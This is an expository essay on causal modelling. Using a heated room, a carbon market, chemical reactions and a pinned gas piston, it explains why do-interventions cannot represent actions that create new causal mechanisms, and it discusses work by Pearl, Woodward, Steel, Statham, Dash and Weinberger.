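# Actions that create new causal mechanisms rather than setting existing variables

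## Causal models and what it means to set a variable

Someone who wants a warmer room can set its electric heater to 5 kilowatts and leave it there, or install a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heater to suit. Turning up the heater changes the value of an existing variable, the heater's output. Installing the thermostat creates a new dependence of that output on the room's temperature.

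Causal models are a well-developed method for predicting the effects of actions like turning up a heater. It is much less clear how far they apply when an action creates a new causal mechanism, such as by installing a thermostat, founding a market or publishing a forecast that people then act on. Causal models go back to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists and philosophers later adopted them, and the notation most people now use comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

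### A room as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence the modeller left out. Three variables are enough for the room: the outdoor temperature O and the indoor temperature T, both in degrees Celsius, and the heater's output H in kilowatts. Their equations are:

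- O = whatever the weather brings (all noise, as far as this model goes)
- H = 3 on odd dates and 1 on even dates
- T = O + 2H

A timer with no weather sensor runs the heater, so only the date affects H, and it enters the model as H's noise term. Without heating, the room is at the outdoor temperature, and each kilowatt adds two degrees. A more careful model would add noise to the equation for T to allow for sunshine and cooking, but leaving it out keeps the arithmetic simple. On an odd date with 8 degrees outside, the room is at 8 + 6 = 14 degrees.

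The equals sign in these equations has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right by convention. The last equation can be rearranged algebraically as H = (T − O)/2, but warming the room by lighting a fire in the grate would not raise the heater's output. A graph shows the direction with arrows from causes to effects. The room's graph has one arrow from O to T and one from H to T, and none between O and H. It leaves out the numbers, so a room in which each kilowatt added three degrees would have the same graph.

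Each equation describes a mechanism, a process that is supposed to keep working when other equations change. The equations leave out much about the room, such as that the windows are shut, the power is on, and the walls have a certain thickness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a similar example of a gas grill. The equation for the flame includes the gas level and the igniter but not oxygen, because the modeller assumes there is enough. T = O + 2H likewise describes a room in a certain condition.

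### Setting the heater and reading the dial

A do-intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by some means that overrides its usual causes. Pearl's notation for turning the heater to 5 kW is do(H = 5). Working out the effect takes four steps:

1. Delete the equation for H.
2. Write H = 5 in its place.
3. Keep the equations for O and T exactly as they were.
4. Solve what remains, which gives T = O + 2 × 5 = O + 10.

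When it is 8 degrees outside, the room reaches 18. On the graph, deleting a variable's equation erases any arrows that point into it, so the change can affect only the variable's effects. In the grill example, a cook might pour in kerosene and light a low flame with a match. The meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays at high and the gas level stays where the knob set it.

Setting the heater to 5 kW is different from observing that it is at 5 kW. The difference doesn't matter when a timer sets the heater by date, because the date is unrelated to the weather. Suppose instead that a tenant sets it to 5 kW on cold days (0 degrees) and 1 kW on mild days (10 degrees), and that half the days are cold and half are mild. The equation for T is the same as before.

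A visitor who reads 5 on the dial can infer that the day is cold, so the room is at 0 + 10 = 10 degrees. A landlord who comes in on a random day and turns the dial to 5 learns nothing about the weather. The room will be at 10 or 20 degrees, with an average of 15. If E denotes the average, then E(T | H = 5) is 10 and E(T | do(H = 5)) is 15.

Turning the heater up from 1 to 5 kW warms the room by eight degrees. In the tenant's log, however, the indoor temperature averages 10 degrees on days at 5 kW and 12 on days at 1 kW, so the heater seems to cool the room by two degrees. This happens because the weather is a confounder, a common cause of the heater's setting and the indoor temperature.

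### Learning the equations

In a real room, someone has to learn the equation for T from records or experiments, and records can fall short however many there are. Every day in the tenant's log is either a cold one (O = 0, H = 5, T = 10) or a mild one (O = 10, H = 1, T = 12). The true equation fits both kinds of day, but so does T = 10 + O/5, in which the heater has no effect. The two equations would give the same values of T however long the tenant kept the log, but for do(H = 5) they give averages of 15 and 11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a more general version, with two systems of linear equations that imply the same correlations among three measured variables but differ on whether intervening on one of them would change another.

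This is a failure of identification, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together do not determine a single answer to the causal question. A different kind of data or stronger assumptions might help, but more data of the same kind will not.

A less reliable tenant would actually make the question easier. If the tenant picks the wrong setting one day in five, the log contains some mild days at 5 kW and some cold days at 1 kW. The raw comparison still misleads, with an average of 12 degrees at 5 kW and 10 degrees at 1 kW. But it is now possible to compare like with like. Cold days come out at 10 degrees with the heater high and 2 with it low, mild days at 20 and 12, so the difference is eight degrees in both kinds of weather. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, give the general formula, which for the room is

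E(T | do(H = h)) = Σ P(O = o) × E(T | H = h, O = o), summed over the outdoor temperatures o.

That is, we average the indoor temperature at the chosen heater setting separately for each outdoor temperature, then weight each average by how common that outdoor temperature is.

The formula works only if every setting occurs in every kind of weather, which anyone can check in the log. O must also account for all the confounding, and the log is not enough to establish that. For example, the tenant may have guests on some evenings who warm the room with their bodies and also ask for more heat. Jakobsen (2021) states in *Causality and Generalizability* that nobody can infer causal effects from observational data without accepting some unfalsifiable causal assumptions.

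An experiment avoids most of this. If the landlord tosses a coin each morning and sets the heater to 5 kW for heads and 1 kW for tails, neither the weather nor the guests can influence the setting. Over many days the plain averages come out at 15 and 7, which is the right difference. Randomised drug trials work the same way. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but not within the trial.

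Experiments also help when the direction of the arrows is in doubt. Suppose X, Y and Z are all correlated, but the correlation between X and Z disappears among cases with the same value of Y. Three graphs fit that pattern: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. Setting X will change Y only if X → Y → Z is correct. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that people often learn about causes by acting and watching the result, while much of the research on causal learning studies the harder problem of inferring causes from passive observation. They also acknowledge that some interventions are too costly, physically impossible or unethical.

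### When the other equations stay put

Step 3 keeps the equations for O and T unchanged. This is an assumption about the world, and the prediction T = O + 10 depends entirely on it. Modularity justifies this step, because it means that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. Lange and Kording give the example of a garden hose, which wets the ground when turned on but doesn't change how rain wets the ground.

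But if the people in the room find 5 kW stuffy and open a window, each kilowatt may add only one degree instead of two, and on the 8-degree day the room reaches 13 degrees instead of 18. The landlord has set H and unintentionally changed the equation for T. Wang and colleagues describe a medical counterpart, in which giving patients a treatment may change their behaviour, or how someone measures or reports the outcome, so that the old equation for the outcome no longer applies.

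A related property, invariance, applies to single equations. An equation is invariant if it keeps holding under a stated range of changes to the system. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, uses the example of a spring. By Hooke's law, F = kx, the force with which a spring pulls back is proportional to how far it is stretched. But a large enough pull deforms the metal, and then the law fails for that spring. So F = kx predicts the force well for do(x = 2 centimetres) but may be useless for do(x = 2 metres), and the equation doesn't specify where between them it fails.

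The equation T = O + 2H has the same weakness. The timer only ran the heater at 1 and 3 kW, so using its records to predict the temperature at 5 kW assumes that the straight line continues above 3 kW. If 5 kW trips the fuse, the heater goes off and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature.

Some equations hold under far more changes than others. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, discusses an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined someone measuring a car's top speed against the pressure on its throttle, on a flat, dry road. The resulting relation might be accurate enough to drive by, but it would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic had adjusted the carburettor. The laws of thermodynamics would still hold in all these cases.

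A barometer's reading falls before a storm because air pressure drives both. If someone repeatedly fixed the dial at high or low, choosing at random, storms would come and go regardless of what it read. The relation between the barometer and the weather therefore survives no intervention on the barometer. For Woodward, a relation between X and Y counts as causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X. This criterion reasonably separates the throttle from the barometer, but it is a weak requirement. Knowing that T = O + 2H is causal does not settle which actions the relation will survive. To work that out, one also needs to know something about heaters, fuses and the habits of the people in the room.

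### Replacing a mechanism

A constant is the simplest replacement for a variable's equation. More generally, mechanism replacement means swapping the equation for another one, possibly with different causes, while keeping the same list of variables. For example, when control of the heater passes from the timer to the tenant, H gets a new equation that contains O, the graph gains an arrow from O to H, and the equation for T does not change. Lange and Kording treat setting a variable to a fixed value as a special case of mechanism replacement.

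For either operation, someone must already have chosen the variables, and someone must supply the new equation. As Lorenz and Tull (2023) observe in *Causal models in string diagrams*, the framework takes the relevant variables as given. It doesn't explain how to find them. A thermostat makes the heater respond to the indoor temperature and to a target temperature, and the target is not among O, H and T. Imagine a landlord who has only seen the room run on its timer and has all three equations correct. An electrician is about to install a thermostat. Can the landlord work out from those equations what the room will do after the thermostat is installed?

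## What counts as creating a mechanism

The landlord cannot predict the thermostat's effect from the three equations, because none of them makes the heater depend on the room's temperature. Installing the thermostat is a mechanism-creating action, meaning an action after which describing the system requires an equation with no counterpart in the earlier model.

An old equation is a counterpart of a new one if it is for the same variable and already contains every cause in the new one. The numbers can differ, so T = O + 2H is a counterpart of T = O + 3H. The timer's equation for H is not a counterpart of one that makes H depend on T, because the timer's equation doesn't contain T. Under this definition, an action that only removes causes doesn't create a mechanism.

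Not every new regularity is a mechanism. If a room is heated on odd dates and a neighbour's dog happens to bark on those dates for a month, the barking will correlate with the room being warm. *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) quotes a condition that rules out such coincidences. A model of a mechanism must describe an organised set of parts, with an invariant generalisation for what each part does. The generalisations must be modular, and the model must show how the overall output changes when someone manipulates the parts or their inputs. A thermostat meets this condition because an electrician could fit a less sensitive sensor without changing the switch or the heater. The dog and the heater don't form an organised set of parts.

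### Five kinds of change

Most actions disturb a model less than a thermostat does. The table sorts five kinds of change, starting with the mildest.

| Kind of change | Example | What happens to the model | Can mechanism replacement express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a value | Turning the heater to 5 kW | H = 5 replaces the equation for H | Yes |
| Changing the strength of an equation | Insulating the room | T = O + 2H becomes T = O + 3H | Yes |
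| Switching between known mechanisms | Handing the dial back to a tenant whose habits are on record | One known equation for H replaces another | Yes |
| Adding a dependence between existing variables | Fitting a thermostat with a fixed target of 20 degrees | H gets an equation that contains T | Yes, if someone supplies the equation |
| Adding variables with their own equations | Founding a carbon market | A permit price appears, and emissions come to depend on it | No |

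Insulation keeps more of the heat in, so each kilowatt now adds three degrees instead of two. With 8 degrees outside and the heater at 3 kW, the room reaches 17 degrees instead of 14.

The tenant's settings for cold and mild days fit H = 5 − 0.4O. If the landlord has recorded both that equation and the timer's, handing back the dial switches between two known mechanisms. A landlord who had only ever seen the timer would have to count the same handover as adding a dependence of H on O.

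The thermostat's place in the table depends on its design. If the factory fixes the target at 20 degrees, the target is a constant in the new equation for H. If a dial sets the target, the target can vary and has its own causes, so the electrician has added a variable as well as a dependence.

Mechanism replacement can express every change that keeps the list of variables, which means everything in the table except the carbon market. Lorenz and Tull set out to cover interventions in full generality, as far as the definition of a causal model allows. They include soft interventions, which alter a variable's equation without fixing its value, and conditional ones, which set a variable according to the value of another. All of these still operate on variables that the modeller has already listed. (The thermostat also makes a loop, since H now depends on T and T on H. Most causal models forbid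 loops, but treating each minute's temperature as a separate variable gets round this.)

Being able to express a change doesn't mean being able to predict it, because someone still has to supply the new equation. So the thermostat with a fixed target counts as both replacing a mechanism and creating one.

A carbon market introduces a permit price, for which the original model has no equation to replace. In that model, a factory's emissions depend on its output and the price of fuel. The government then caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms trade them. The permit price depends on the cap and on how badly firms want to emit, and the factory's emissions now depend partly on that price.

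If a carbon tax raises the price of emitting a tonne from zero to 30 euros, it is reasonable to treat the tax as setting an existing variable. In a permit market, though, nobody sets the price. It may rise in a cold winter and fall in a recession. The old model has no equation for working out the price, and would still lack one if it had listed the price in advance with a value of zero.

The definition gives slightly odd results in some cases. Suppose someone swaps the heater for an air conditioner, so that T = O − 2H. This counts as changing the strength of an equation, from 2 to −2, although the machinery is entirely new. A stricter definition could also require the equation's sign or general shape to stay the same, but anyone can apply the looser one by comparing two graphs.

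### Steel's structure-altering interventions

The closest established notion is the philosopher Daniel Steel's "structure-altering intervention". He defined it in a 2006 article on methodological individualism, the view that social phenomena should be explained in terms of the behaviour of individuals. He returned to it in *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book about when a causal finding about one population carries over to another. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that these interventions change the causal structure itself, and that for Steel policy interventions tend to be of this kind. On that view, when an economic model forecasts well in ordinary times but fails after a policy change, the failure doesn't discredit the methods of economics, because the model was accurate for the structure that existed before the policy altered it.

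In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott quotes an example that Steel took from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including poor villagers who lived on wages from field work. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found that renting combine harvesters suited this better than hiring labourers, so wages suffered. The landowners also had less reason to keep up the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies they had used to secure reliable workers.

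A policy can have surprising effects because the people who planned it misunderstood the system. Trott distinguishes this from Steel's kind of case, in which the planners may have understood the system correctly until the policy changed it. A planner in the village could have known exactly how wages depended on the size of the harvest and still have made wrong predictions for the years after the irrigation.

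In a master's thesis, den Ottolander contrasts such actions with Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, one that changes an outcome Y by way of a variable X and does nothing else of importance. It has five conditions:

1. The intervention causes X.
2. It overrides the other causes of X.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is statistically independent of the causes of Y that bypass X.
5. It leaves the relations between Y and those other causes as they were.

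The landlord's coin toss comes close to meeting all five conditions. The irrigation project fell far short, because it affected parts of the village economy that nobody had meant to change.

Steel's category includes more than mechanism creation. Insulating a room alters its causal structure by changing how strongly the heater acts, and cutting the heater's cable alters it too, but neither adds a cause to any equation. In the village, the old tie between field work and wages weakened, the customs around it decayed, and a rental market for machines became important, all at the same time. These changes were also side effects, whereas an electrician fits a thermostat to change what the heater responds to. The philosopher Francesco Guala, who disagrees with Steel about how findings carry over, describes something closer to the electrician's case. In den Ottolander's account, Guala sees policy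 design as building a new mechanism from theory, experimental results and local knowledge.

Steel's 2006 article gives no procedure for predicting the effects of a structure-altering intervention. This is hardly a fault in an article about explanation, but the term alone will not help a landlord or planner forecast those effects.

### Choosing which laws govern a reaction

The philosopher Georgie Statham reached a similar idea from organic chemistry, where chemists routinely change the system on purpose. The main example is the reaction of 1-phenylpropyne, a hydrocarbon, with hydrogen chloride (HCl). It has two possible products, the E form and the Z form, which contain the same atoms arranged differently in space. The E form appears faster because it has the lower energy barrier, but the Z form is more stable.

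A chemist who runs the reaction cold and stops it early can isolate the E form. At higher temperatures and over longer times, the products keep converting until they reach equilibrium, when more than 95 per cent of the mixture is the Z form. Chemists say the cold, short reaction is under kinetic control and the hot, long one is under thermodynamic control.

Different laws are useful in the two cases. Under kinetic control, what matters is the speed of each competing reaction, which is proportional to

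k = A × e^(−B/Rθ).

Here B is the energy barrier, θ is the absolute temperature and R is a physical constant. A stands for how often molecules collide at a suitable angle, and the exponential is the chance that a collision has enough energy to get over the barrier. At equilibrium, speed no longer matters. The ratio of the Z form to the E form is then

K = e^(D/Rθ),

where D is the amount by which the free energy of the Z form is lower.

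Statham argues that the chemist intervenes on the causal system itself by choosing the time and temperature. The choice determines which laws govern the outcome, and an ordinary causal model, kinetic or thermodynamic, then describes what the remaining variables do. Statham compares this to a toy that changes from a car into a robot. The car will roll down a slope and the robot won't, so a child who changes the toy's form also changes how it responds to being put at the top of a slope.

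Statham draws a larger conclusion from this about Woodward's theory, which ties the concept of causation to its use in manipulating the world. If the point of knowing causes is to find relationships that people can exploit, then it matters a great deal that people can also create such relationships. Statham's models show how this might work. The kinetic model has a variable for the catalyst, a substance that lowers the energy barrier, because a catalyst can determine which product forms fastest. The thermodynamic model has no such variable, and B doesn't appear in the formula for K. So a chemist who stops a reaction early can choose the product by choosing the catalyst, which wouldn't work at equilibrium. Letting a reaction reach equilibrium makes other methods available. For example, when an acid and an alcohol combine to form an ester and water, removing the water pushes the reaction towards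 the ester.

Statham concedes that an ordinary causal model of the phenylpropyne reaction also exists. It takes the fast product and the stable product as given, and makes the final product a function of reaction time and temperature. This model is enough for a chemist who only wants to obtain one product or the other, but the two-stage description is better for understanding what the reaction has in common with other reactions under kinetic control.

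A single set of rate equations, with a forward and a backward speed for each product, can cover the whole reaction. Suppose the E form appears ten times as fast as the Z form. Early on there is little of either product to convert back, so the mixture is about ten to one in favour of E. Later the forward and backward flows balance and the ratio settles at K. On this description, a chemist who stops the reaction early sets a value for time and leaves the laws unchanged.

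By the definition used here, neither the chemist nor the child creates a mechanism. The chemist already knows both sets of laws, and the child already knows both forms of the toy, so each is switching between known mechanisms. Statham is still right that an action can make a relationship usable when it was useless a moment before. The first chemist to find a new type of reaction, or the toy's designer, would be a stronger example of someone creating a mechanism. Statham also says that interventions on the causal system still need a formal treatment.

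### Four hard cases

Statham describes a molecule with two carbon–carbon double bonds that closes into a ring when a chemist adds a ruthenium catalyst. With a molybdenum catalyst, the same molecule rearranges into an open chain. Each catalyst makes a lower-energy route available, so adding one seems to be a clear case of creating a mechanism.

But in Statham's model of such reactions, the catalyst's identity is a variable that can take the value "none", so adding a catalyst only sets that variable. A simpler model might have variables only for temperature and concentrations and treat the barrier as a fixed number, in which case adding a catalyst changes the strength of an equation. Lowering the barrier by 10 kilojoules per mole at room temperature speeds a reaction up nearly sixtyfold. If a chemist's model contains only the ring, the molybdenum catalyst introduces a product that has no variable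 or equation in the model, so adding the catalyst creates a mechanism.

Suppose a town bans wood fires, but nobody enforces the ban and people go on burning wood as before. The council has not yet created a mechanism, because people's fires still depend on the weather and the price of wood.

A neighbouring town passes the same ban and hires inspectors, and its residents are so afraid of the fine that nobody lights a fire. Neither town ever collects a fine, but in the second town lighting a fire would lead to one. Fines there now depend on fires, even though the town's accounts never show it. Similarly, after a thermostat is fitted in July, the heater stays off for weeks but would come on if the room got cold. Whether an action has created a mechanism depends on how the system would respond to an intervention, which past records may not reveal.

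The first town's ban might still have effects if some residents obey any law on principle, or if an insurer refuses to pay for damage from an illegal fire. In either case, the ban has created a mechanism, though not the one the council intended.

Cutting the heater's cable destroys a mechanism without creating one. T = O + 2H becomes T = O, and the old equation already contained O. According to Russo, Steel uses a separate term, "disrupting factor", for something that blocks every mechanism leading from a cause to its effect.

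Destruction is often easier to predict than creation, because the old model already contains whatever is left. The landlord can predict the effect of cutting the cable by deleting a term. But if a burglar tears out the timer, the heater might stay at its last setting or shut off, and the landlord can't tell which from the equations. A cold tenant may also respond by buying a paraffin stove, which adds a new variable to the room, but then the purchase creates the mechanism, not the destruction.

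**Forming a habit.** Someone who turns up the heater on coming home every evening for two months may end up doing it without thinking. On each of those evenings, the person only sets a value. By the end, the heater's setting depends on the person's arrival, which it didn't at the start, and this dependence didn't begin on any particular evening.

The definition covers this case only if "action" can mean the whole two months. A psychologist might instead use a model with a variable for habit strength, which grows with each repetition and determines how likely the person is to reach for the dial. In that model, forming the habit gradually raises the value of an existing variable and doesn't create a mechanism.

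### Is the notion merely subjective?

Whether the catalyst and the habit count as created mechanisms depends on the model. If a modeller can turn a created mechanism into a mere change of value by adding a variable, the distinction may seem to reflect only how the modeller chooses to describe the case.

The choice of model depends partly on people's purposes. Woodward holds that a model should include variables for changes that are serious possibilities in the context. By that standard, it was right to leave oxygen out of the model of the gas grill. Statham thinks practical aims influence the choice more than this. Chemists divide reactions into kinetic and thermodynamic ones because they want to make new compounds, and someone with other aims might never have divided them this way. Statham concludes that Woodward's approach leads to a version of pragmatism about causation.

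But once the model is fixed, the verdict no longer depends on anyone's purposes. Whether a word is missing depends on the dictionary, but two people with the same dictionary can look it up and agree. Similarly, anyone who has the landlord's three equations and knows how the thermostat works can check whether any of those equations is a counterpart of the new equation for H.

The room also changes in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone models it. Before the electrician comes, lighting a fire in the grate has no effect on the heater's output. Afterwards, a fire makes the heater turn itself down. Anyone who tries the experiment will get the same two results, but models differ in whether they already included the second.

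The notion becomes empty if people can pick the model after seeing what happened. With hindsight, the landlord can always add a variable for "thermostat present", fill in the right equation and describe the installation as switching that variable on. So someone has to have stated the model before the action, and they should have been able to use it to predict the result. A sufficiently detailed physical description of the house, the wiring and the people might cover every device anyone could install there, and relative to that description no action would create a mechanism, but the landlord has no such model. Statham makes a related point about the overstretched spring, which a lower-level model could cover both before and after Hooke's law fails.

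An electrician who has fitted hundreds of thermostats has an equation for how a thermostat affects a heater. The electrician can therefore treat installing one as switching between known mechanisms, while the landlord treats it as creating a new mechanism, and both can be right.

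## Why setting a variable can never add a dependence

Whatever value the landlord gives the heater, the three-equation model will not respond to the weather as a room with a thermostat does. The argument for this has nothing to do with heaters in particular:

1. do(X = x) deletes the arrows into X and changes no others.
2. So the graph after a do-intervention is part of the graph before it, with nothing added.
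3. Some actions leave a system with a dependence that was absent before.
4. So no do-intervention on the modelled variables represents those actions.

The first line is the definition of a do-intervention, and the second follows from it. Setting several variables at once can't add an arrow either, because it only deletes more of them. The third line is a claim about the world, and one thermostat is enough to establish it. The argument doesn't apply to mechanism replacement, which can add an arrow whenever someone supplies the new equation. But the landlord's coin tosses and the averaging formula for the tenant's log both estimate the effect of do(H = h), and neither shows what the new equation for H will be.

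"Dependence" here means an arrow in the graph. Setting a variable can produce a new correlation, but not a new arrow. Suppose a tenant matches the heater to the weather so exactly, with H = (20 − O)/2, that the room is always at 20 degrees. The log then shows no relation between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. If the landlord fixes the heater at 5 kW, each one-degree change outdoors changes the room temperature by one degree. This correlation is new, but the arrow from O to T was already in the graph, and the tenant's adjustments had been cancelling its effect.

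### The thermostat in numbers

The electrician's thermostat sets H = 4(20 − T), which is four kilowatts for every degree by which the room falls short of 20. The old equation T = O + 2H still holds, and putting the two together gives

T = O + 8(20 − T), so 9T = O + 160, so T = (O + 160)/9.

When it is 8 degrees outside, the room settles at about 18.7 degrees with the heater at 5.3 kW. If it gets nine degrees colder outside, the heater goes up to 9.3 kW and the room cools by only one degree. This applies up to 20 degrees outside, above which the heater is off.

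Under do(H = h), the room is at O + 2h, so a nine-degree drop outdoors costs nine degrees indoors for every value of h. The landlord can choose h to get one day right, but the prediction then fails as soon as the weather changes:

| Outdoors | Indoors with the thermostat | Indoors under do(H = 5.33) | Indoors under do(T = 18.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17.67 | 9.67 | 18.67 |
| 8 | 18.67 | 18.67 | 18.67 |
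| 17 | 19.67 | 27.67 | 18.67 |

Setting the indoor temperature directly makes it independent of the outdoor temperature, O. If it were possible to set O, the indoor temperature would still rise one degree for each degree of O. Do-interventions on this model can therefore produce a slope of one or zero, but not the thermostat's slope of one ninth.

A landlord could reproduce the thermostat's temperatures exactly by setting the heater by hand all winter, to 5.33 kW on one day and 9.33 kW on another. Each setting is a do-intervention. But the landlord would have to calculate each one from H = 4(20 − T), the equation the model lacks. A series of do-interventions can imitate a new dependence only if someone outside the model already follows it.

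### A pin in a piston

Fitting a thermostat is clearly different from turning a dial. More surprisingly, an action can set an existing variable to a value in the ordinary way and still add arrows to the causal graph.

A cylinder of gas stands in a bath of warm water, closed at the top by a freely sliding piston with a weight on it. The ideal gas law relates the gas's pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature θ by PV = kθ, where k is a constant. The law alone has no causal direction. To find one, Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, uses the economist Herbert Simon's method of asking what the surroundings determine independently of the gas law. With a free piston, the weight determines the pressure and the bath determines the temperature. The volume is therefore the effect, given by V = kθ/P, with arrows from P and θ to V.

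Now someone pushes a pin through the cylinder wall to hold the piston in place. The pin determines the volume and the bath still determines the temperature, so the pressure must be P = kθ/V. This model has arrows from V to P and from θ to P, neither of which was in the free-piston model.

Suppose the gas fills 3 litres at 300 kelvin and a pressure of 1 atmosphere, so that k in the gas law PV = kT is 0.01. Someone inserts the pin and heats the bath to 400 kelvin. The free-piston model represents the pin as do(V = 3), which deletes the arrows into V and leaves the equation P = 1 unchanged, so it predicts that the pressure will stay at 1 atmosphere. The pressure actually rises to 1.33 atmospheres. The prediction violates the gas law, since 1 × 3 does not equal 0.01 × 400.

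Dash and Druzdzel (2001) called the requirement that fails here the "Manipulation Postulate". It states that manipulating a variable removes at most the arrows into that variable from the system's causal graph and changes nothing else in the graph. The second line of the argument above is similar but concerns an operation on paper. The postulate concerns a physical action and the graph that is correct afterwards, so an experiment can violate it. Weinberger explains that an action violates the postulate only if it deserves to count as an intervention on some variable and the resulting system has an arrow that the original graph lacked. The pin seems to count as an intervention on the volume, because it holds the volume fixed and affects the pressure only through the volume.

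Inserting the pin therefore counts as creating a mechanism for someone who has only the free-piston model, even though the gas obeys the same law as before. Other systems raise the same problem. Dash and Druzdzel proved that a general class of equilibrium models, which describe systems that have settled down, must violate the postulate. Weinberger's further examples are oscillators, bodies in a viscous fluid and a common type of amplifier circuit.

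### Settling first or holding first

The missing arrows appear in a model of how the piston moves. If the gas is too compressed for the weight to hold the piston down, its pressure pushes the piston up. The volume grows, the pressure falls, and after some bouncing the piston comes to rest where the gas pressure balances the weight. At every moment, volume and temperature cause pressure, and pressure changes the volume by accelerating the piston.

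Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, compared two routes from a dynamic model like this to a prediction about the pinned gas. One is to let the model settle, which gives the free-piston graph, and then apply do(V = 3). The other is to apply do(V = 3) while the piston can still move, which sets its velocity and acceleration to zero, and then let everything else settle. The second route gives P = kθ/V and the first doesn't. Dash's name for the property that fails is Equilibration-Manipulation Commutability. A model M has it if, for every variable X and every set of variables U,

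Equilibrate(Do(M, U = u), X) = Do(Equilibrate(M, X), U = u).

A real cylinder ends up in the same state whether or not the gas had settled before the pin went in. So the two routes can't both be right about it, and the one that lets the gas settle first is wrong.

Dash points out that people commonly build a causal model from a system in equilibrium, then use it to predict the effects of interventions. Dash's simulations confirmed that a model learned this way will not support causal reasoning if the property fails. In a simulated bathtub, four different graphs were correct on different time scales, and changing the time step recovered each one. Some manipulations may even leave no equilibrium to predict, as when holding the force on the bottom of the piston constant breaks the feedback.

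A different thermostat design has the same problem. Suppose it gradually raises the heater's output while the room is below 20 degrees and lowers it while the room is above. The system comes to rest only at T = 20, which takes 6 kW on an 8-degree day. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) gives a mechanical procedure for finding the arrows in a settled system. The procedure pairs each equation with one unknown that it determines, then draws arrows to that unknown from the equation's other variables. Here T = 20 can only determine T, so T = O + 2H has to determine H. The settled graph therefore has an arrow from T to H and none from H to T. If we apply do(H = 5) to this graph, we predict that the room stays at 20 degrees, but it would cool to 18. If someone holds the heater at 5 kW from the start, H is no longer an unknown, and T = O + 2H correctly determines T.

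The thermostat with H = 4(20 − T) doesn't have this problem because the room's temperature directly affects how fast the room warms or cools. *Learning Why Things Change* (2012) summarises Dash's conditions for when settling and manipulating commute. They commute for a variable that directly affects its own rate of change. If a variable regulates itself only through others, as the volume does through the pressure, they are bound to conflict for some manipulation.

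The pinned piston can also be modelled correctly. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) keeps track of which variable's motion each equilibrium equation came from. The balance of forces, P = 1, came from the motion of the piston, so it belongs to the volume. Replacing it with V = 3 leaves the gas law in place and gives a pressure of 1.33 atmospheres. The free-piston graph had assigned the gas law to the volume instead, so do(V = 3) deleted the wrong equation. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) places the failure in the step from equations to a graph. In the equations, intervening before the system settles gives the same result as intervening afterwards. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) likewise describes a class of dynamic models for which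 this order makes no difference when they are turned into causal models.

This weakens the piston as evidence against do-interventions, since careful bookkeeping recovers the missing arrows from a model of the same cylinder. It doesn't weaken the landlord example, because even a minute-by-minute model of how the room warms up under the timer has no arrow from the indoor temperature to the heater for bookkeeping to recover.

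### Letting go

Weinberger draws a different lesson from the piston. Pulling the pin out of the pinned cylinder lets the gas expand or contract until its pressure matches the weight. This adds arrows from P and θ to V that the pinned model lacks. So the pinned model fails to predict the effects of removing the pin, just as the free-piston model fails to predict the effects of inserting it.

But the Manipulation Postulate rules out only the free-piston model. Inserting the pin corresponds to do(V = 3), so that model makes a false prediction about it. Removing the pin, or "letting go" of the volume, corresponds to no do-intervention, so the pinned model makes no prediction about it. Weinberger calls this "a blind spot in the formalism" and concludes that neither model is at fault, since each is correct for the cylinder in one condition.

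The same asymmetry appears with a thermostat. In a model of a room with a thermostat, do(H = 5) represents an electrician disconnecting the thermostat and wiring the heater to run at 5 kW. No do-intervention represents the electrician later reconnecting the thermostat.

Dynamic models do have an operation for releasing a variable, which is to let it settle. Weinberger uses this to explain why the order of operations matters. Dash had described manipulations as shocks that knock a system out of equilibrium, like pushing the piston down and releasing it so that it returns to where it was. But do(V = 3) clamps the piston indefinitely, so the gas comes to rest in a different way. We have no reason to expect clamping and releasing to produce the same causal relationships. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) adopts this account, in which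 a single dynamic model yields both sets of arrows.

Weinberger admits a difficulty with the free-piston model, which assumes that people can set the pressure by changing the weight. The weight presses on the top of the piston, while the gas's pressure acts on the bottom, and the two forces are equal only once the piston has come to rest. One might even argue that pulling out the pin is an intervention on pressure. The pinned model would then violate the postulate too. Weinberger takes this as a further reason to drop the postulate, since it would rule out a model derived by applying do to the dynamic one.

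Weinberger seems right that blaming one model and excusing the other is arbitrary. But someone still has to predict what the pin will do, and nothing in the free-piston graph marks the volume as a variable to leave alone. Weinberger grants that this is a practical limitation. An engineer who had only that graph would conclude that sealing the cylinder and heating it is safe.

Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Generalized Structural Causal Models*, propose giving each equation a list of the interventions under which it holds. In their toy market, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. For the cylinder, the gas law would hold under every intervention, and P = 1 would hold unless someone fixes the volume, which gives the right pressure after the pin goes in. But the lists only cover interventions that fix the model's own variables, so a thermostat would not appear on any of them.

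### Was the model ever wrong?

A defender of the landlord's model could say that it never made a false prediction. It predicts what happens if someone sets the heater to a value and disturbs nothing else. Fitting a thermostat is a different kind of action, so the result can't count against the model.

This is true, and it agrees with the argument's conclusion that no do-intervention represents the thermostat. A landlord who writes down do(H = 5.33) for the electrician's visit has misused a good model. But whenever a prediction fails, one can defend the model in the same way, by saying that the action wasn't the intervention the model was about.

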